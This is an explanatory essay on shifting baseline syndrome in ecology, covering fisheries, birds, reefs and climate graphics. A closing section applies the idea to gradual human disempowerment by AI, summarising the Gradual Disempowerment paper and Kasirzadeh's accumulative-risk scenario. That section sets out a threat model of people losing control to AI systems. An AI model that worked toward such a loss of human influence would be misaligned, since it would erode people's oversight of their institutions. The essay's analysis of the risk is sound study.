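On average, participants thought that morality had held steady until about the time they were born and had declined since. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"*, part of a project that reruns recent psychology studies, repeated this last experiment and gave it the highest possible score for replicability. This makes the pattern more trustworthy but doesn't confirm the explanation. Mastroianni and Gilbert say that the two biases are only one possible explanation.

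### When people miss a decline and when they imagine one

People's ratings of the years before they were born look much like what generational amnesia would produce. When people have no information about a period, they seem to assume it was stable, so they would miss a decline that happened before their time.

People can imagine a decline within their own lifetimes or overlook a real one, and the information that reaches them probably has a lot to do with it. Americans hear constantly about crime and cruelty, and they believe that morality is declining. In Harbin, people who got their information about the local environment from state-run television knew slightly less about its past condition than others did. One 28-year-old bank clerk had learned from television, wrongly, that the river had never been seriously polluted in this century. These correlations don't prove that the media caused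 the errors, but they suggest that people tend to imagine a decline where bad news is plentiful and to overlook one that is seldom reported, such as the disappearance of an unremarkable shark.

Memory illusions are also more likely when people recall vague qualities than when they recall things they can count, because vague qualities leave more room for imagination. A researcher who asks about "the state of nature" should expect more of them than one who asks how many grouper a boat landed. Memories of countable things are also easier to check. A fisherman who misremembers his best catch may have kept a photograph or a receipt, but there is no similar record of how kind people were in 1980.

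However, nostalgia can distort memories of the natural world too. If fishermen remember good catches better than poor ones, their accounts will exaggerate even a real decline and widen the gap between what old and young fishermen report. Soga and Gaston acknowledge that memory illusions may bias the age differences they attribute to shifting baselines. Port records and photographs can confirm that fish declined without confirming that the decline was as large as an old fisherman describes.

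One person's account can also mix accurate memories with doubtful ones. A 69-year-old cleaner told Gao that her husband used to collect wild duck eggs from the swamp and that she pickled them. The swamp did exist, and the researchers suggest that tastes and emotions may have helped her remember it. She also said the eggs were much more delicious than today's, but there is no official record of that.

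## How common the effect is and whether it changes decisions

Most of the evidence so far comes from single places, such as a fishing village in Brazil or a village in Yorkshire. For their 2024 review, Soga and Gaston found 73 quantitative studies, from 30 countries, that compared the environmental baselines of people of different ages or levels of experience. Four of the studies covered two kinds of perception each, which gave 77 results to compare.

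In 55 of the 77 results, older people held the higher baseline, meaning they described a better state as normal or reported more decline. Younger people held the higher baseline in 9, and the other 13 were unclear or contradictory. The review's main figure for how often older people held the higher baseline is 85.9% (55 of 64), which leaves out those 13 results. The share of all 77 is 71%.

Soga and Gaston left out unclear results because they used a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided split, and an unclear result is neither heads nor tails. But they counted a result as unclear when less than 70% of a study's findings pointed the same way, so the headline figure omits the studies in which the effect was patchy. The overall pattern holds even if all 13 unclear results are counted against the effect. The split would then be 55 to 22, and a fair coin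 would produce one at least that uneven less than once in a thousand sets of 77 tosses.

### Fish and weather

The results were much more consistent for fish than for the climate:

| Subject of the study | Results | Older people's baseline higher | Younger people's baseline higher | Unclear | Older higher, share of clear results | Older higher, share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
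| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 77% | 57% |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 96% | 96% |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 60% |
| All | 77 | 55 | 9 | 13 | 86% | 71% |

More than half of the results concern climate, and the share of those in the expected direction depends heavily on whether unclear results are counted. Of the 42 climate results, 24 went in the expected direction, which is 77% of the 31 clear results but only 57% of all 42.

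Soga and Gaston offer several explanations for the gap. Fish stocks may have declined more. Most of the climate studies took place in poorer countries, where a bad season can ruin a crop, so farmers of every age may pay close attention to the weather. Publication bias may also contribute, because researchers who study fishers often set out to find a difference between old and young, and may not have published when they found none.

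A few missing studies could explain the difference between the subjects. Five or six unpublished fishery results in the opposite direction would lower the fishery figure from 22 of 23 to roughly the climate figure of 77%. Evening up the count for all subjects together would take 46 such results, which seems unlikely in such a small field.

The sample is also narrower than the number of countries suggests. Sixty of the 77 results come from farmers, fishers and others whose work depends directly on nature, and 40 of the 42 climate results come from Africa and Asia. The pattern is similar in other groups, but the evidence is limited to 17 results. Older people held the higher baseline in 12 of them and younger people in 2.

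### What counting results leaves out

Soga and Gaston counted how many studies found a difference in each direction, because the studies were too varied to combine into an average effect. This method, called vote counting, gives a survey of a dozen people the same weight as a survey of a thousand, and a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. It also counts differences that aren't statistically significant.

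The reported size of the effect varies widely. In Alaska, the share of people who thought water had become dirtier and scarcer was over 70% lower in younger generations than in older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted bottom-dwelling species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference. Even the large gaps are hard to interpret, because older people have had longer to see things change.

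The studies scored an average of 2.0 out of 5 for quality, which Soga and Gaston class as moderate. About half accounted for at least one other factor that might explain the result, such as gender. Only 16% justified their sample size, and none compared participants with people who refused. Most also lacked precise records of past conditions. Soga and Gaston argue that almost all of the places studied really were deteriorating, so older people are unlikely to have imagined the change, though they may still have exaggerated it.

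Every study in the review was cross-sectional. Each questioned people of different ages at one point in time, so none can show a population's baseline falling. Suppose that 60-year-olds in a fishing village consider 100 kg a normal catch, and 30-year-olds consider 50 kg normal. If a second survey 30 years later finds that the new 60-year-olds answer 50 kg and the new 30-year-olds 25 kg, the village's baseline has halved. If they answer 100 kg and 50 kg again, the baseline hasn't moved, and people just expect more as they get older. The first survey looks the same in both cases, which is why Soga and Gaston call for studies that follow baselines over time.

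### Rising standards

Younger people held the higher baseline in only 9 of the 77 results, and most of those differences were not statistically significant. Upward shifts may be rare, but few researchers have looked for them. Nearly all of the studies also took place where conditions were getting worse, so there was little chance of finding people whose standards had risen as the environment recovered.

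Seven of the nine results concern climate, so what people have heard about climate change may also have influenced them. A young farmer who has heard a lot about it on the radio may report more change than her grandfather does. Soga and Gaston would count her as having the higher baseline, although nothing around her has improved and her idea of a normal year may be the same as his.

### Two villages in the sugarcane

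*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (2026), by da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, found no age gap in how people in north-eastern Brazil thought their surroundings had changed. The study compared two communities surrounded by sugarcane plantations. One is next to a forest degraded by fires, logging and firewood collection, while the other is next to an 84-hectare fragment that a sugar company patrols to keep out fires and hunters. The researchers expected old and young people to disagree more beside the degraded forest.

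Researchers asked 210 residents of two communities whether each of ten native medicinal trees and shrubs had become more common, less common or stayed the same since their childhood, or since they first came across it. The answers did not differ significantly by age in either community. Older people tended to know more medicinal species than younger people, but this gap was no wider in the community beside the degraded forest.

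The question may have been too blunt to reveal a difference. An 80-year-old who saw a tree almost vanish and a 25-year-old who saw it become slightly scarcer would both answer "less common". The researchers also had no independent record of how common the plants used to be, so they could not check the answers. Da Silva and colleagues add that people grow these species in their own orchards, which would keep the plants familiar even as the forest declined. The study covered only one community of each kind, and the researchers call it exploratory.

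The researchers also asked who had learned about the plants from others, and from whom. Teaching beside the degraded forest depended more heavily on a few age groups, which the researchers took as a sign that the knowledge would be easier to lose there. This evidence is slim because each network contained only seven age groups.

### Paying for a reef

A lower baseline matters most if it leads people to choose differently. Someone who thinks a bare reef is normal has less reason to pay for its recovery. McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018), in *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*, tested this with an online survey of 422 residents of Okinawa, in southern Japan. (McClenachan is the researcher who measured the Key West trophy fish.)

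Residents first said how the local reefs had changed over the previous ten years. About two-thirds reported a decline in the coral or the fish. The residents then saw a series of cards and chose one of three possible futures on each. Two of the options included protected areas and a monthly payment, with various effects on coral, fish catches and coastal building. The third had no protected areas and cost nothing.

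The researchers used these choices to estimate what people would pay for a protected area that improved all three things by 30%. Those who had noticed a decline in the reefs would pay $256.80 a year, and the others $102.50.

The dollar amounts are doubtful. The highest price in the paper's price list is 1,000 yen a month, or about $100 a year at the exchange rate McClenachan and colleagues used. The larger estimate is about two and a half times that, so it comes from extending a statistical model well beyond the choices people made. Nobody had to pay, either. The finding that people who noticed a decline were keener on protection is more secure than the estimate of how much more they would pay.

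It is less clear that noticing the decline made them more willing to pay for protection. People who love the reef probably visit it more, notice its condition and want to protect it, whatever they think it used to look like. The results give this explanation some support. Most of the extra willingness to pay was for having a protected area at all, regardless of what it achieved. If people had wanted to restore a reef they remembered, we might expect them to value extra coral much more, but the evidence that they did was weak (significant only at the 10% level).

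McClenachan and colleagues suggest that the cause might be loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. People who have noticed the decline would see protection as recovering something lost, while those who haven't would see it as a gain. An experiment could test this by showing old photographs of the reef to a randomly chosen half of the residents before they made their choices.

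The survey also defined "shifted baseline" as failing to report a decline over ten years. It didn't measure what respondents thought a normal reef looks like, or compare generations.

### Believing that a law has worked

People can also misjudge how much remains to be done because they are wrong about the present. For *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* (2018), Lovell, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 40 fishers and divers on the Caribbean islands of Montserrat, Antigua and Barbuda. On average, those with less than 15 years' experience named fewer than one kind of sea animal as depleted, while those with more than 30 years named six.

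Part of this gap came from the interview design, because the researchers asked less experienced people only about the years they had seen for themselves. That problem doesn't affect another result, in which everyone rated how common five declining groups, including coral, lobster and grouper, were at the time of the interview. The most experienced people typically called them rare, and the others called them common. They were judging the same waters in the same month, so they were probably using different standards. However, the difference in ratings was only just statistically significant, and only between the most and least experienced people.

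Even the veterans' baseline may have been low. Several people treated the 1980s and 1990s as the time when the sea was healthy, and people on Montserrat often chose the years before the 1995 volcanic eruption. Yet conch on Montserrat showed signs of depletion in the 1960s, and a map from 1784 is marked "sharks without number" west of Antigua and Barbuda. The eruption badly damaged the reefs, which may have made earlier damage from fishing easy to overlook.

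Lovell and colleagues had not expected interviewees to report that some animals were recovering. Half said that turtles were increasing, and many credited new conservation laws. But Antigua and Barbuda had closed the turtle season only three years earlier, and green turtles take 35 to 50 years to produce a new generation. The researchers called this a "policy placebo effect", in which people perceive a recovery because they know about a law that should produce one.

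The argument from generation times isn't conclusive, because if people stop killing adult turtles, numbers can rise long before any hatchlings grow up. The researchers hadn't planned to study the effect and say they can only speculate about its causes. Some fishers may have reported a recovery because they hoped the authorities would lift the restrictions.

If the effect is real, it could make a shifted baseline more harmful. Suppose a bay once held 100 turtles and now holds 20. A fisher who thinks 40 is normal, and who believes a new law has already raised the number to 35, will conclude that the recovery is almost complete. Lovell and colleagues also mention the more hopeful possibility that people who think a law has worked will trust the next one and aim higher, but they did not measure what people went on to support.

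### Two centuries of fishing on the Dogger Bank

Conservation agencies also choose baselines. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC), which advises the British government, set conservation objectives for the British part of the Dogger Bank, a huge underwater sandbank in the North Sea. It assessed the bank's condition using data from the previous ten years. The objectives were to maintain the bank's natural processes and restore its structure, diversity and typical species to "favourable condition". The JNCC would judge whether management had succeeded by comparing the bank with a forecast of its condition if the objectives were not met.

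In *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, Plumeridge and Roberts (2017) compare this with much older evidence, including fishermen's testimony to official inquiries between 1866 and 1893. In 1840, one boat could catch about a ton of halibut on the bank in a day. From 2006 to 2009, all the boats recorded there together landed an average of 2.1 tonnes of halibut a year. The cod catch fell by 98%, from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to an average of 114 tonnes a year from 2006 to 2009.

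Catches are an imperfect guide to how many fish there are, since they also depend on the number of boats and what they are trying to catch. The old witnesses also disagreed. Line fishermen told the 1866 inquiry that trawlers had ruined the bank, while some trawlermen said it had more haddock than ever. Both had a stake in the answer, because the inquiry was considering restrictions on trawling. The commissioners sided with these trawlermen because total landings were still rising. They overlooked that each line fisherman was catching far less for his effort and that trawlers were working new parts of the bank. By 1893, trawlermen were complaining of scarcity as well.

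So the bank had almost certainly lost most of its large fish long before the JNCC's data began. Plumeridge and Roberts conclude that the objectives were unambitious, and *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* adds that they left out restoring fish communities.

However, neither paper shows that anyone at the JNCC thought the bank of 2002 was in its natural state. Officials may have known its history and still preferred recent surveys, which are easier to defend than a fish merchant's memories. The law also shaped the task, since Britain was protecting the bank as an example of a type of sandbank rather than as a home for halibut. Germany's objectives for its own part of the bank included porpoises and seals, which suggests that the choice of what to protect mattered as well as the choice of baseline.

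A modest target didn't prevent a strict measure, either. The *Dogger Bank SAC Decision Document* records that the Marine Management Organisation, which regulates fishing in English waters, decided it had to ban bottom-towed fishing gear from the site through a 2022 byelaw. Trawls of various kinds had brought in 94% of the 2006–2009 catch. As early as 1884, a witness told an inquiry that closing the bank would bring more fish. The JNCC has also replaced its earlier advice with *Supplementary Advice on Conservation Objectives for Dogger Bank Special Area of Conservation* (2022). The ban could let the bank recover well beyond what anyone had in mind in 2012, though a low target might still lead officials to declare success too early.

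### People who set targets

Fishing records can show that a target is low, but to find out whether inexperience lowers targets, researchers have to ask the people who set them. In the study of British reserve managers described earlier, researchers asked 44 professionals and volunteers in England who manage, monitor or set targets for birds what they thought the current, maximum and target numbers were for each of six species. The researchers then paired more experienced people with less experienced ones and compared their answers.

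The professionals' experience made no significant difference to any of the three numbers for any of the six bird species. The relation between their experience and how highly they ranked each bird as a conservation priority varied by species, and only one species showed a possible sign of generational amnesia. Jones found an effect on priorities among the public, so the professionals' result probably doesn't mean that birds are a poor subject for detecting one.

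Forty-four people make at most 22 pairs. With 22 pairs, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but it cannot reliably detect a small one. Jones thought any difference was too small to matter, but her estimates are uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so a moderate effect remains possible.

Managers may also agree because they work from the same records. If a reserve's plan takes its target from a count made in 1995, a warden with 30 years' experience and one who started last spring will probably both give that number. A study that compares colleagues would miss any loss before 1995, since they would all share the same low baseline. A veteran and a new recruit at the JNCC, working from the same ten years of surveys, might well also have written the same objectives for the Dogger Bank.

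## What keeps an older standard in use, and which past should count

How people can recover an older standard depends on why they lost it. If older people still remember the earlier state, younger people can ask them. If everyone who knew it has died, someone has to reconstruct it from documents, bones or museum specimens. If swings between good and bad years hid a slow decline, only a long run of measurements will reveal it.

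Asking earlier cohorts is easy, but knowledge is lost at each handover. In the earlier model of four fishing careers, where half of the knowledge was passed on each time, the fourth cohort put the loss at 75% when it was actually 91%. A document can reach later cohorts directly. If the fourth cohort reads that the stock was once 1,000 tonnes, and weights this figure equally with the 162 tonnes it found on its first day, its baseline is 581 tonnes and it puts the loss at 85%. To do as well by word of mouth, every cohort would have to pass on about three-quarters of what it knew.

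### Evidence from before anyone counted

Since Pauly's plea for anecdotes, the use of old records to study the sea has become its own field, historical marine ecology. *Systematic review of global historical marine ecology* (del Valle, Hayes et al., 2025) examined 543 of the field's articles and found that 68% relied on documents such as catch records and newspapers, 7% on interviews and 1% on museum specimens. Most of the rest combined several kinds of source. One article traced sharks in the Mediterranean back to 480 BCE, using Greek histories and Roman mosaics.

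About 85% of the articles found a decline, and those that found an increase used significantly more recent data, as we would expect if short records tend to begin after the worst losses. But researchers probably also choose species they know people have hunted or fished, so the figure doesn't mean 85% of marine species have declined. Coverage is also patchy, with nearly as many articles on the California Current as on the whole Indian Ocean.

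Old sources sometimes correct mistakes about how a species naturally lives. *Bones, shells and baselines* (Roberts, Thurstan and Scourse, 2025) gives the example of the European flat oyster. Overfishing and disease had kept it scarce for so long that conservationists thought it naturally lived scattered over the seabed. Historical research showed that it used to build reefs, which gives restoration projects a quite different goal.

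Archaeological evidence reaches further back but is harder to interpret. In southern Brazil, heaps of discarded shells rise to 50 metres. Roberts and his co-authors point out that people could have built them by gathering a few shells a day for thousands of years, so their size alone doesn't prove that the sea was very rich. Archaeologists have to date the layers to find out how fast a heap grew. Remains of animals that no longer live in an area are clearer evidence. Roman sites in the Mediterranean have yielded the remains of three grey whales, a species now extinct in the Atlantic.

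Paintings can help too. The 17th-century artist Frans Snyders painted fish stalls with sturgeon, halibut and cod over a metre long. The fish are huge by today's standards but within the natural range for their species, so he had probably seen fish of that size. However, one of the stalls includes a South American tortoise, which suggests that Snyders wasn't trying to show what was common locally.

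For *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025) studied the ear bones of snapper, a New Zealand fish. These bones grow in layers whose chemistry reflects the water the fish lived in. The researchers compared 63 bones from old Māori rubbish heaps with 20 that officials had kept from 1975 and 130 from recent catches. Snapper once spent more time in estuaries and later moved to saltier water. Lilkendey and colleagues link the change to New Zealand's industrialisation, when settlers rapidly expanded farmland. That is plausible, but they had no bones from between the 18th century and 1975, so the bones alone can't show when in that period the change happened.

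### Fifty-one years of trawling

Slow trends call for regular measurement instead. Canadian government scientists have trawled the southern Gulf of St Lawrence every September since 1971. *Substantial loss of trawlable biomass and lack of recovery* (Burbank, Rolland and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first 51 years, which cover 6,440 fishing locations and 122 kinds of fish and crustacean.

Between 1974 and 1991, the average tow brought up 284 kg of fish. The figure dropped to 162 kg in 1992 and then declined slowly, averaging about 110 kg. A scientist who started work in 1992 and used only data from that year on would put the loss at about a third (1 − 110/162 ≈ 0.32). With the full series, she would put it at about 61%.

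What the scientists measured also matters. The number of fish per tow stayed near 800 until 2009 and was higher in recent years, so anyone who only counted fish might have thought the sea was doing well. But the fish had apparently become smaller, and cod's share of the catch by weight fell from about half in the 1980s to 7% in the last few years of the series.

Keeping such a series going takes a lot of work. Swain, Ricard and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessment of the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence Atlantic Cod* that the survey has changed its regular ship three times. When ships or nets changed, the scientists ran trials to measure how catches differed between the old and the new, because larger catches from a better net could otherwise be mistaken for a recovery. In 2003 a fire disabled the ship, and its replacement reached so few stations that the scientists leave that year out of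 their cod models.

The survey also started late. People have fished this cod stock since the 16th century or earlier, and landings peaked at 104,000 tonnes in 1956, 15 years before the first survey. The stock was low in the early 1970s. Swain and Chouinard (2000) describe a rapid recovery, and cod were plentiful again by the early 1980s. A scientist who took the first five years of the survey as normal would have thought the 1980s were a boom. Population estimates that go back 69 years fill part of the gap, but they still leave out more than three centuries of fishing.

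Burbank and colleagues acknowledge that the sea was not pristine in 1971, and that their series is subject to shifting baselines because at least two generations of scientists have worked on it. They think a long survey can guard against the problem if people consider all of it. But people don't always use the data they have. Pinhorn and Halliday (2016), in *Perspectives provided by bottom trawl transect surveys*, estimated fish stocks off Newfoundland from research trawls of the 1950s and 1960s that the official assessments did not include. There may have been good reasons to leave those surveys out, since they followed a different design, but they were among the earliest data available.

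### Witnesses and restored places

A fisher who was 20 when southern Gulf cod landings peaked in 1956 would turn 90 in 2026, so there isn't much time left to ask people who fished then. But living witnesses aren't enough to keep an older standard in use. Lilkendey and colleagues cite research on inland Māori communities where elders remembered far more pigeons, eels and kiwi, but that knowledge hadn't fully reached younger members, who thought today's numbers were normal.

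Asking older people directly and writing down their answers at least keeps their knowledge from depending on who happens to listen, and it lets others check what they said. Roberts and his co-authors describe how researchers in coastal Peru used 275 old photographs to test what local people said about changes in the fish.

Where no witnesses survive, a restored site could show people what a document can only describe. This might answer Kahn's objection that facts about the past don't change a sense of normal formed in childhood. A child who snorkels over a rebuilt oyster reef might come to see reefs as normal. The idea is plausible but largely untested, and it depends on accurate history. If conservationists had kept believing that oysters naturally live scattered, they would have built scattered beds, and the child would have learned the wrong baseline from a supposedly restored site.

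### Whether the lake froze

A record also has to make an impression on people. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether its format matters. They recruited 799 Americans online and analysed the answers of 766. All read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. About half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, so that neither format had an advantage.

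People who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the effect size as 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would rate the effect higher than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures.

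Liu and colleagues explain the result as an illusion of sudden change. The chance of a freeze fell steadily in the data, but a run of mostly frozen winters followed by a run of mostly unfrozen ones looks like a sudden change. In a second experiment, with 398 recruits, 73% of those who saw a lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature record. In both groups, people who perceived a shift rated the effect of climate change higher. A statistical model designed to find sudden shifts made a similar mistake. It could attribute a gradual drift in temperature to ordinary variation between years, but a yes-or-no record has no such variation to account for the change.

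Losing a skating lake is also sadder than seeing a line rise on a graph. To test whether this mattered, the researchers relabelled the lake graphs as winters above or below 29°F and showed 200 people either the original or the relabelled version. The wording made a difference when the trend was faint but not when it was clear. The main result also held for 247 people who saw data from five real lakes.

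The method's drawback is that the sudden shift that impressed people never happened. Other striking graphics can mislead people much more. *Know Your Stripes?* tested "warming stripes", which show each year's temperature as a coloured band. On average, participants thought the world had warmed by about 6°C since 1850, roughly four times the true figure. Adding dates and temperatures to the stripes raised the share of accurate answers from 26% to 52%.

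A yes-or-no record is also useful only while the answer varies. Once the lake has stopped freezing, every later winter looks the same, however warm it gets. Liu and colleagues showed people 80 years of data at one sitting, but they point out that people experience climate year by year. They don't know whether people would get used to a lake that no longer freezes. Getting used to it might take only a few years, judging by how quickly Americans stopped tweeting about unusual weather.

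Participants in these experiments didn't have to do anything about the climate, and changing what people do seems to be much harder. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) combined trials with about 3 million observations. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations while an intervention lasted, with no evidence that it continued afterwards. By the same conversion as before, a random person who received an intervention would do better than a random person who didn't about 53% of the time.

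*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The largest effects were a 2.3% increase in belief in climate change and a 2.6% increase in support for climate policies. None of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that led to tree planting, and several got them to do less. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that some of its 17 interventions made people more willing to act, but it measured their intentions rather than their actions.

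These trials tested many kinds of persuasion but were not about historical baselines, so they are only an indirect guide. They suggest that showing people an old photograph once won't change much. A historical record may have more effect through institutions, because a rule or target, once in force, doesn't depend on the public staying impressed. Roberts and colleagues say that historical research helped conservation groups win the 2022 trawling ban on the Dogger Bank.

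### Choosing among pasts

Even with a good record, people must still choose which part of it to use as a baseline. Jones and Cuypers (2025) argue in *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* that facts about the past can never settle this choice alone. (This is Elis Jones, not the Jones who studied British birds.) Sponges or microbes dominated some reefs long before humans had any influence, but hardly any conservationists want those reefs back. People who choose a baseline with plenty of coral and large fish rely partly on their values, much as economists do when they decide which prices belong in a measure of inflation.

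The sea near Japan is a harder case. As it warms, tropical fish move north into the kelp forests and eat the kelp, which makes room for coral. Jones and Cuypers note that one could welcome this change as a refuge for threatened reefs or deplore it as the invasion of a kelp forest. We could not decide between these views from the site's history alone, even if we had a complete record of it.

Some critics would rather set goals for the future. The ecologist Young Choi argued in 2004 that an ecosystem restored to suit a past environment may not survive in the coming one, and that restorers should aim for ecosystems that will work under future conditions. Southern Gulf cod illustrate the appeal of this approach. Swain and colleagues estimated the spawning stock at about 14,000 tonnes in 2018, or 4% of its 1985 level. About 55% of the adults were dying each year from causes other than fishing,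 compared with a normal rate of 18%, and grey seals appeared to be the main cause. Swain and colleagues expected the stock to keep shrinking even with no fishing, so a manager could not return it to its 1985 level by restricting boats. Killing seals might help, but managers can't use a trawl survey to decide whether cod matter more than seals.

Roberts and colleagues concede that "absolute baselines" are a problem, because climates and human societies have always changed. They defend using the past as a source of benchmarks from several dates, which show what a sea can support and how particular activities affected it. This seems right, because people who have known only a depleted sea will probably set modest goals for its future. They would still have to decide what they want, but knowing the record can keep them from assuming that the present is the most they could have.

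A dispute over northern cod, a separate stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, shows how much depends on the choice. In *Canada Needs a Reality Check on Northern Cod "Recovery"*, Schijns (2025), a scientist at the campaign group Oceana Canada, objects to the government's decision in 2023 to lower its danger threshold for the stock. The change moved northern cod out of the "critical zone" without adding any fish. These are her figures for the 2025 spawning stock of about 524,000 tonnes:

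| Standard | 2025 stock as a share of the standard |
|---|---|
| Danger threshold since 2023 (260,000 tonnes) | About 200% |
| Danger threshold before 2023 (790,000 tonnes) | 66% |
| Level between 1954 and 1970 | About 50% |
| Level before fishing | About 25% |

A danger threshold estimates how low the stock can go before it has trouble recovering, and scientists can reasonably revise it when they get new data, as the government did. It isn't meant to describe a normal stock, so the new threshold isn't a shifted baseline. Rice, a contributor to the fisheries science website Sustainable Fisheries UW, admits that nobody can place the threshold with complete confidence but thinks the stock is well above it. He is also very confident that no way of managing the fishery could make the stock much larger under current conditions. Schijns's stronger complaint is that the government has set no upper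 standard for a healthy stock. Without one, people may come to treat getting out of danger as a recovery.

### When people are content with less

Telling people what they have lost may be worthwhile even if they are happy with what remains. The philosopher Jon Elster gave a reason in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that has unintentionally adjusted to what is available. The fox's contentment is no evidence of what the grapes are like. Elster distinguished this from learning by experience. If the branch were lower, the fox would probably change its mind, but someone who had tried the grapes and disliked them would still refuse them.

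The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. He argued that people with little hope of improvement may learn to want less, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they live. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier. They may have expected so little that poor health seemed normal, though they may also have been reluctant to complain to a stranger.

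People's contentment with present conditions is weak evidence that nothing has been lost, but it doesn't prove a loss either. In the early 19th century, many people in Britain thought it normal for young children to work in mills. Few people today who learn how those children lived would want that norm back. Even in the southern Gulf, the lobster catch rose from about 2 kg per tow in the years up to 2013 to 40 kg in 2021, partly because the water had warmed and there were fewer fish on the seabed. A lobster fisher may have good reasons to prefer the sea as it is now.

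To tell an improvement from a loss that people have stopped noticing, one can show them the full record and ask whether they endorse the change. The record would have to include what the earlier state was like, how certain the evidence for it is, who gained and lost, and what people would have to spend or give up to go back. As the lake experiment shows, the format can affect the answer, so it is better to present the same history in more than one way.

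It helps to ask people whether they would take the old state back if they had to give up nothing for it, and whether they would still take it back given what they would really have to give up. A former cod fisher who says yes to the first question and no to the second knows what he has lost and has decided to live with it. If lobster fishers say no to both and cod fishers say yes to both, they disagree about whose livelihood matters more, rather than suffering from amnesia, and somebody has to settle that disagreement politically.

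The test can fail when people have adapted so thoroughly that the record doesn't affect their preference. A person who has never skated may look at 80 years of ice data and feel that nothing is missing. To check, we could ask people in a town whose lake still freezes whether they would give up the ice for milder winters, but loss aversion may bias their answers. If both towns prefer the frozen lake, the town without ice has probably lost something. If both prefer mild winters, the change is probably an improvement. If each prefers what it has, we can't learn much about the lake from their answers.

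## Whether a gradual loss of human agency to AI would follow the same pattern

Some researchers worry that people could gradually lose control of their societies without any machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. A state that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate and listen to them. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, every state could come to resemble an oil state, and firms would need people less too. People might still vote, and might even be richer, but they would have less and less influence over what happened.

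The "accumulative" hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) is that harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken a society until some shock makes it collapse for good. In her scenario for 2040, the shock is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents.

Kulveit and colleagues say that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, but their explanation is mostly about coordination. Firms that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, so even people who saw the whole process might fail to stop it. The paper comes closer to describing a shifted baseline when it suggests that economic growth could mask the loss of influence, and that people may not realise how much their influence depends on their labour because they have never seen a society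 that could do without it.

Kasirzadeh compares her scenario to the boiling frog, but the blind spots she describes are in institutions. People who study the everyday harms of AI and people who study catastrophes work separately, so risks can build up unnoticed between the two fields. Her diagram of the slow path shows partial recoveries along a worsening trend. This resembles Diamond's description of creeping normalcy, in which fluctuations hide the trend.

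Neither paper tests whether people's idea of normal would drift. The research on fish, birds and weather can suggest an answer only if the conditions are similar.

### Years instead of centuries

The cod and grouper declined over decades or centuries, while AI chatbots came into daily use within a few years. If people lost agency that quickly, most of them would be old enough to remember how things used to be. Generational amnesia would matter little at first, and the danger would come from personal amnesia and from people accepting a series of small steps.

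Fast change should also be easier to see. People who judge the present against an average of recent years perceive change in proportion to its yearly rate, so a loss spread over ten years would feel about ten times as large as the same loss spread over a century. But the feeling fades once the change stops. If a firm handed most of its decisions to AI between 2025 and 2035 and then handed over no more, the new arrangement would feel normal by 2040 to staff who judge by the past five years.

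People can miss a change even when it takes only a few years. In the laboratory, many people failed to notice a chimney fade away over 12 seconds. In EDUCAUSE's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), a teacher describes students who, over about three years, went from using AI as a writing assistant to depending on it, too gradually to notice. This is one teacher's impression, and some of the students may have noticed and been glad of the time they saved.

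Even if AI improves quickly, people could lose influence slowly, because courts and ministries take a long time to change how they work. The loss might then take long enough for generational turnover to matter after all.

### Who remembers working without AI

Workplaces replace people much faster than families do. Suppose a claims office adopts AI, and then 15% of its staff leave and are replaced by new hires each year, with everyone equally likely to leave. After five years, 44% of the staff would have worked there before AI (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44), and after ten years only 20%. In a fishing village where careers last 30 years and fishers' ages are evenly spread, two-thirds would still be fishing after ten years.

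The 15% turnover rate is only an illustration, and how many of the original staff remain also depends on who leaves. If half of the posts turned over at 30% a year and nobody ever left the other half, average turnover would still be 15%, but 51% of the original staff would remain after ten years. Newcomers may also remember doing the same job without AI somewhere else, but that source of memory would disappear as the rest of the profession adopted AI.

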